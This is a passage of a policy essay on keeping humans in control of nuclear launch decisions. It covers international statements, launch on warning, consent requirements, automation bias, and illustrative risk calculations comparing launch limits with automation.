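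On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the nine opponents included the United States, Britain and France, along with Russia, Israel and North Korea. The three Western powers may have objected to the text rather than the principle. The resolution's operative paragraphs, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), also urge nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. A government whose president had chosen a list of responses in advance could claim to comply, on the grounds that the president initiated the decision by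 choosing them.

Talks in 2026 produced more statements than commitments. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In October, India told the UN that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). A year earlier, Su and her co-authors had listed India, Russia, Israel and North Korea as having no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of all nuclear weapons, but The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the meeting.

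| Statement | What people must control | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Which actions are critical |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | The same, for the president's decisions to start and end nuclear use | How many weapons one approval can cover |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | What happens before and after the decision |
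| US defence act, fiscal 2025 | The execution of the president's decisions | Whether a choice made months earlier counts as a decision |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications, with or without AI | What control and oversight consist of |
| Parties to the ban treaty, December 2026 | All nuclear weapons | How a government should ensure control |

None of these statements specifies a number of weapons. A system that could launch even one warhead by itself would conflict with human control, whereas a president who released a thousand with a single order would comply with the statements. Governments have come closest to a numerical limit in separate UN talks on autonomous weapons in general. A 2024 UN report on those talks, which Su and colleagues summarise, lists what a human operator should be able to do, including restrict the "scale of use" and switch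 the system off. The report therefore includes a limit as one part of human control rather than a replacement for it. The talks ended in November 2026 with an agreement to hold more, and left open whether any future rules would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Some governments without nuclear weapons dislike the principle for a different reason. Their officials have said in closed meetings that insisting on human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Because of such objections, the United States left the nuclear pledge out of the version of its 2023 declaration on military AI that it asked other countries to support.

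### Deciding after an attack is confirmed

Critics of human approval say that a missile attack leaves too little time for it. The shortage of time comes partly from the United States' choice in 1979 to adopt launch on warning as an option for its silo missiles. A Soviet missile took about 30 minutes to arrive and the launch sequence took at least five, which left at most about 25 minutes to detect the attack, assess it, reach the president and decide (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, *Prove It Before You Use It*, 2023).

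A government that waits for the first explosion doesn't face this deadline. Gronlund and colleagues propose taking the silo missiles off high alert and allowing a launch only after the United States has confirmed a nuclear detonation on its own or an ally's territory. Even a convincing false alarm could not then cause a launch. The United States could wait and still retaliate because most of its weapons are on submarines, which an enemy cannot target at sea.

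Even the silos may be less vulnerable than the policy assumes. Falcone and his co-authors cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles survive a first strike. The United States could also have more warheads per target after the attack than before it, since many Russian silos would be empty. For example, suppose it starts with 400 warheads for 400 targets, or one per target. If 200 warheads survive and 250 of the targets are now empty silos, it has 200 warheads for the remaining 150 targets.

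Falcone and colleagues support "decide under attack", a compromise proposed by the retired admiral James Winnefeld. When a warning arrives, the president can order a delayed strike by some or all of the forces. The president cancels the order if the warning proves false, but it stands if the president dies or loses contact. This removes the main reason for haste, because an enemy can no longer prevent retaliation by killing the president a few minutes after the warning.

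However, the delayed order works like a dead hand once contact is lost. Suppose a president gives such an order in one false alarm out of five, and communications fail during one delay in 1,000. The chance of a mistaken launch is then one in 5,000 per false alarm. A hacker who could fake the warning and also cut the links would make that chance much higher. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but reply that the president would have other ways to get through, since in a false alarm no attack would have damaged anything. The crews could add a stronger safeguard by refusing to carry out a delayed order until they had independent evidence of a nuclear explosion.

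Other countries are not obviously moving this way. A retired Chinese missile officer quoted by Su and colleagues said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. Some analysts think India is also building the ability to launch on warning. A country with few, vulnerable missiles has reason to launch quickly. The remedy is a force that can survive an attack, which is expensive and takes years to build. A launch limit does not solve this problem, because a small automatic force also has to survive until its launch conditions are met.

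### A second official's consent, and what happens if leaders die

Requiring human approval also makes safety depend on the judgment of whoever gives it. In 1974, as Congress considered impeaching President Nixon, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told the military chiefs to pass any emergency order from the president through him or the secretary of state first, although he had no legal power to require this.

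Gronlund and colleagues would make such a check official by requiring consent from the next two people in the line of succession, normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House of Representatives. Each would have to judge whether the president was fit to give the order and whether the attack was lawful. They could veto the plan but not rewrite it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already tracks where these officials are, so the Pentagon could reach them quickly, perhaps within the ten minutes that launch on warning allows. The national security experts Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would instead require approval only for a first use of nuclear weapons. The defence secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Gronlund and colleagues object that a president could fire both of these officials but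 not the vice president or the Speaker.

Requiring several people's consent protects well against a reckless or unstable president but less well against a false alarm. If each of three people would wrongly approve a launch one time in five, and they judged independently, all three would approve one time in 125. But in a false alarm they would all hear the same mistaken briefing. If this led them to the same conclusion every time, all three would approve one time in five.

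One objection to requiring human approval is that an attack might kill the people who must give it. The United States prepares for this through succession. The vice president has a separate briefcase with launch options and codes, and when most of the leadership gathers in one place, a "designated survivor" stays elsewhere with another. So the United States needs automation only if everyone with authority is dead or unreachable while the weapons and the links to them still work. An enemy could hardly count on achieving this, and a little doubt may be enough to deter it. The objection is much stronger for North Korea, where nobody could approve a launch after Kim's death unless he had shared his authority.

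### Approval that becomes a formality

A person can approve a launch without independently judging whether it is justified. Falcone and colleagues explain that operators tend to trust an automated warning system too much because real attacks almost never happen. The system correctly reports "no attack" day after day, but a device that could only report "no attack" would have the same record. This record doesn't show how often the system would be right when it did report an attack.

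*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives an example from conventional war of the danger of relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. In February 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The American military was using AI in that war to identify possible targets, which made targeting much faster. An officer with two minutes to assess a nuclear warning would also find it hard to check the intelligence behind the machine's conclusion, although such a warning differs from a list of targets.

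Agahi also thinks that AI could improve missile warning. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software to reject false missile tracks based on an object's speed, shape and altitude. Similar tools could detect a faulty sensor before anyone acted on its data. This would make human approval safer if officers could still see the data and disagree with the software.

The US military already uses AI in its nuclear work. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, said that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He was talking about analysing data, not launching weapons. Scharre and Depp say that AI in nuclear operations is a lower priority than the Pentagon's other uses of the technology.

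Fail-safe reviews are meant to find the weaknesses in such systems. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States carried one out in 2022. The group argues that reviewers can no longer assume that the systems behave as designed, that they can be adequately tested, or that human judgment remains central. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) also calls for independent audits, regular reports from the military on its use of AI, and automated "firebreaks" that block AI actions leading to nuclear escalation.

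A firebreak would be a limit of zero launches without human approval, and software that enforced it could fail in the same ways as software that enforced a limit of ten. Reviewers could also measure whether approval had become a formality by inserting realistic false warnings into exercises without telling the officers, and counting how many the officers accepted.

### Launching a few weapons and then waiting

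A government might try to combine the two safeguards with a system that launches, say, three weapons as soon as its conditions are met, then locks until a person decides whether to launch the rest. This seems to offer fast retaliation while keeping any larger attack under human control.

Suppose a false warning arrives at noon. The system fires three missiles at 12.05, an officer reaches the president at 12.10, and the missiles land at 12.35. The president can refuse to fire more and can telephone the other side, but nobody can call back the first three. The first decision a person makes is therefore whether to continue a nuclear war that a machine has already started. This is harder than deciding how to respond to the false warning, because by 12.30 the other side may have launched real missiles in reply.

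The benefit of this design depends on who is still alive.

| | Leaders alive and in contact | Leaders dead or cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | Three weapons leave a few minutes sooner than leaders could have ordered | Three weapons leave, and the rest wait for an order that may never come |
| False alarm | Three weapons leave by mistake, and leaders decide about the rest | Three weapons leave by mistake, and nobody can explain this to the other side |

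If the leaders are alive, they could have decided about the first three weapons as well. If they are dead and nobody replaces them, no one will approve further launches, and the design is just a small automatic force. The design helps only if the first three weapons would not survive the few minutes or hours that a human decision takes. A government could avoid that problem by putting those weapons on a submarine.

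The system would be safer if it waited first, for perhaps a day, and launched its three weapons only if nobody with authority had answered by then. After a false alarm, the leaders would have a day to cancel the launch, and their approval would come before any nuclear use. A false alarm combined with a day-long loss of contact could still cause a launch, though requiring evidence of explosions would make this much less likely. Retaliation would come later than in the first design, but the threat of losing a city tomorrow should deter an attacker about as well as the threat of losing it in half an hour.

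### When a limit saves more than automation costs

A launch limit reduces the damage from a mistake, but it may also lead a government to believe that automation is safe enough to adopt, which makes a mistake more likely. The limit reduces the overall risk only if the first effect is larger.

Suppose, using assumed numbers, that with human approval and no limit, the chance of a mistaken launch is one in 10,000 a year, and such a launch would kill 10 million people. That averages 1,000 deaths a year. Now suppose the government adopts a limit and automates the system. The limit cuts the deaths from a mistaken launch tenfold, to one million, but automation raises the chance of one twentyfold, to one in 500 a year. The average doubles to 2,000 deaths a year.

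| Design | Yearly chance of a mistaken launch | Deaths if it happens | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval, no limit | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 1,000 |
| Human approval, with limit | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 100 |
| Automatic, with limit | 1 in 500 | 1 million | 2,000 |
| Automatic, no limit | 1 in 500 | 10 million | 20,000 |

The limit cuts the average tenfold whether or not people approve launches, so a government can use both safeguards, and on these figures the best design does. The chance of any mistake also matters to the people who might be hit. Over fifty years, it is about 0.5 per cent with human approval and about 10 per cent with automation.

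If automation makes a mistake *a* times as likely and the limit divides the harm from a mistake by *b*, expected damage is multiplied by *a*/*b*. The limited automatic system therefore has lower expected damage than a system with human approval and no limit only if *a* is smaller than *b*.

The value of *a* depends largely on how well people check warnings. In the example, one convincing false warning arrives every 500 years on average. The automatic system acts on every one, while people reject 19 out of 20. If approval became a formality and people rejected only half, the chance of a mistaken launch with human approval would rise to one in 1,000 a year, and average deaths to 10,000 a year. The limited automatic system would then cause one-fifth as many deaths on average. Human approval is safer only if the share of false warnings people reject is larger than the share of damage the limit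 prevents. If the limit prevents 90 per cent of the damage, people must reject more than 90 per cent of false warnings.

Nobody knows whether people would stop false alarms at the break-even rate of nine in ten. They stopped all four of the Cold War false alarms described earlier, but four successes in a row would happen one time in 16 even if people stopped only half of all false alarms, and about two times in three if they stopped nine in ten. The record suggests that people do far better than approving every launch, but it is too short to show whether they reach the break-even rate.

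The example also understates the danger of the limited system in two ways. First, it assumes that the limited system replaces the rest of the arsenal. If a government automated ten weapons and kept hundreds more under human command, the new system's 2,000 expected deaths a year would add to the existing 1,000, tripling the expected damage. Second, the example leaves out retaliation. Suppose a mistaken launch of 100 warheads brings an average of 100 in return, and a mistaken launch of ten brings an average of 20. The limit then reduces the total from 200 warheads to 30, less than a sevenfold cut. If deaths are proportional to the number of warheads, a twentyfold rise in the chance of a mistake triples the expected damage instead of doubling it.

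However, if people might mistakenly launch thousands of weapons, a limit of ten could reduce the deaths from a mistake several hundredfold, including deaths from famine. That reduction would outweigh a twentyfold rise in the chance of error, as long as the thousands of other weapons no longer existed or were much less likely to be launched by mistake.

Perimeter's defenders claim that automation makes leaders less likely to launch by mistake, because a leader who is sure of retaliation can wait. Suppose automation raised the chance of a small mistaken launch only fivefold. The automatic force would then cause an average of 500 deaths a year, but total expected deaths would still fall if leaders also became less than half as likely to launch the rest of the weapons by mistake. A system that required evidence of nuclear explosions would have the best chance of keeping the increase to fivefold,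 since none of the four Cold War alarms involved an explosion. But leaders who waited for the same evidence would also have launched nothing in those four cases.
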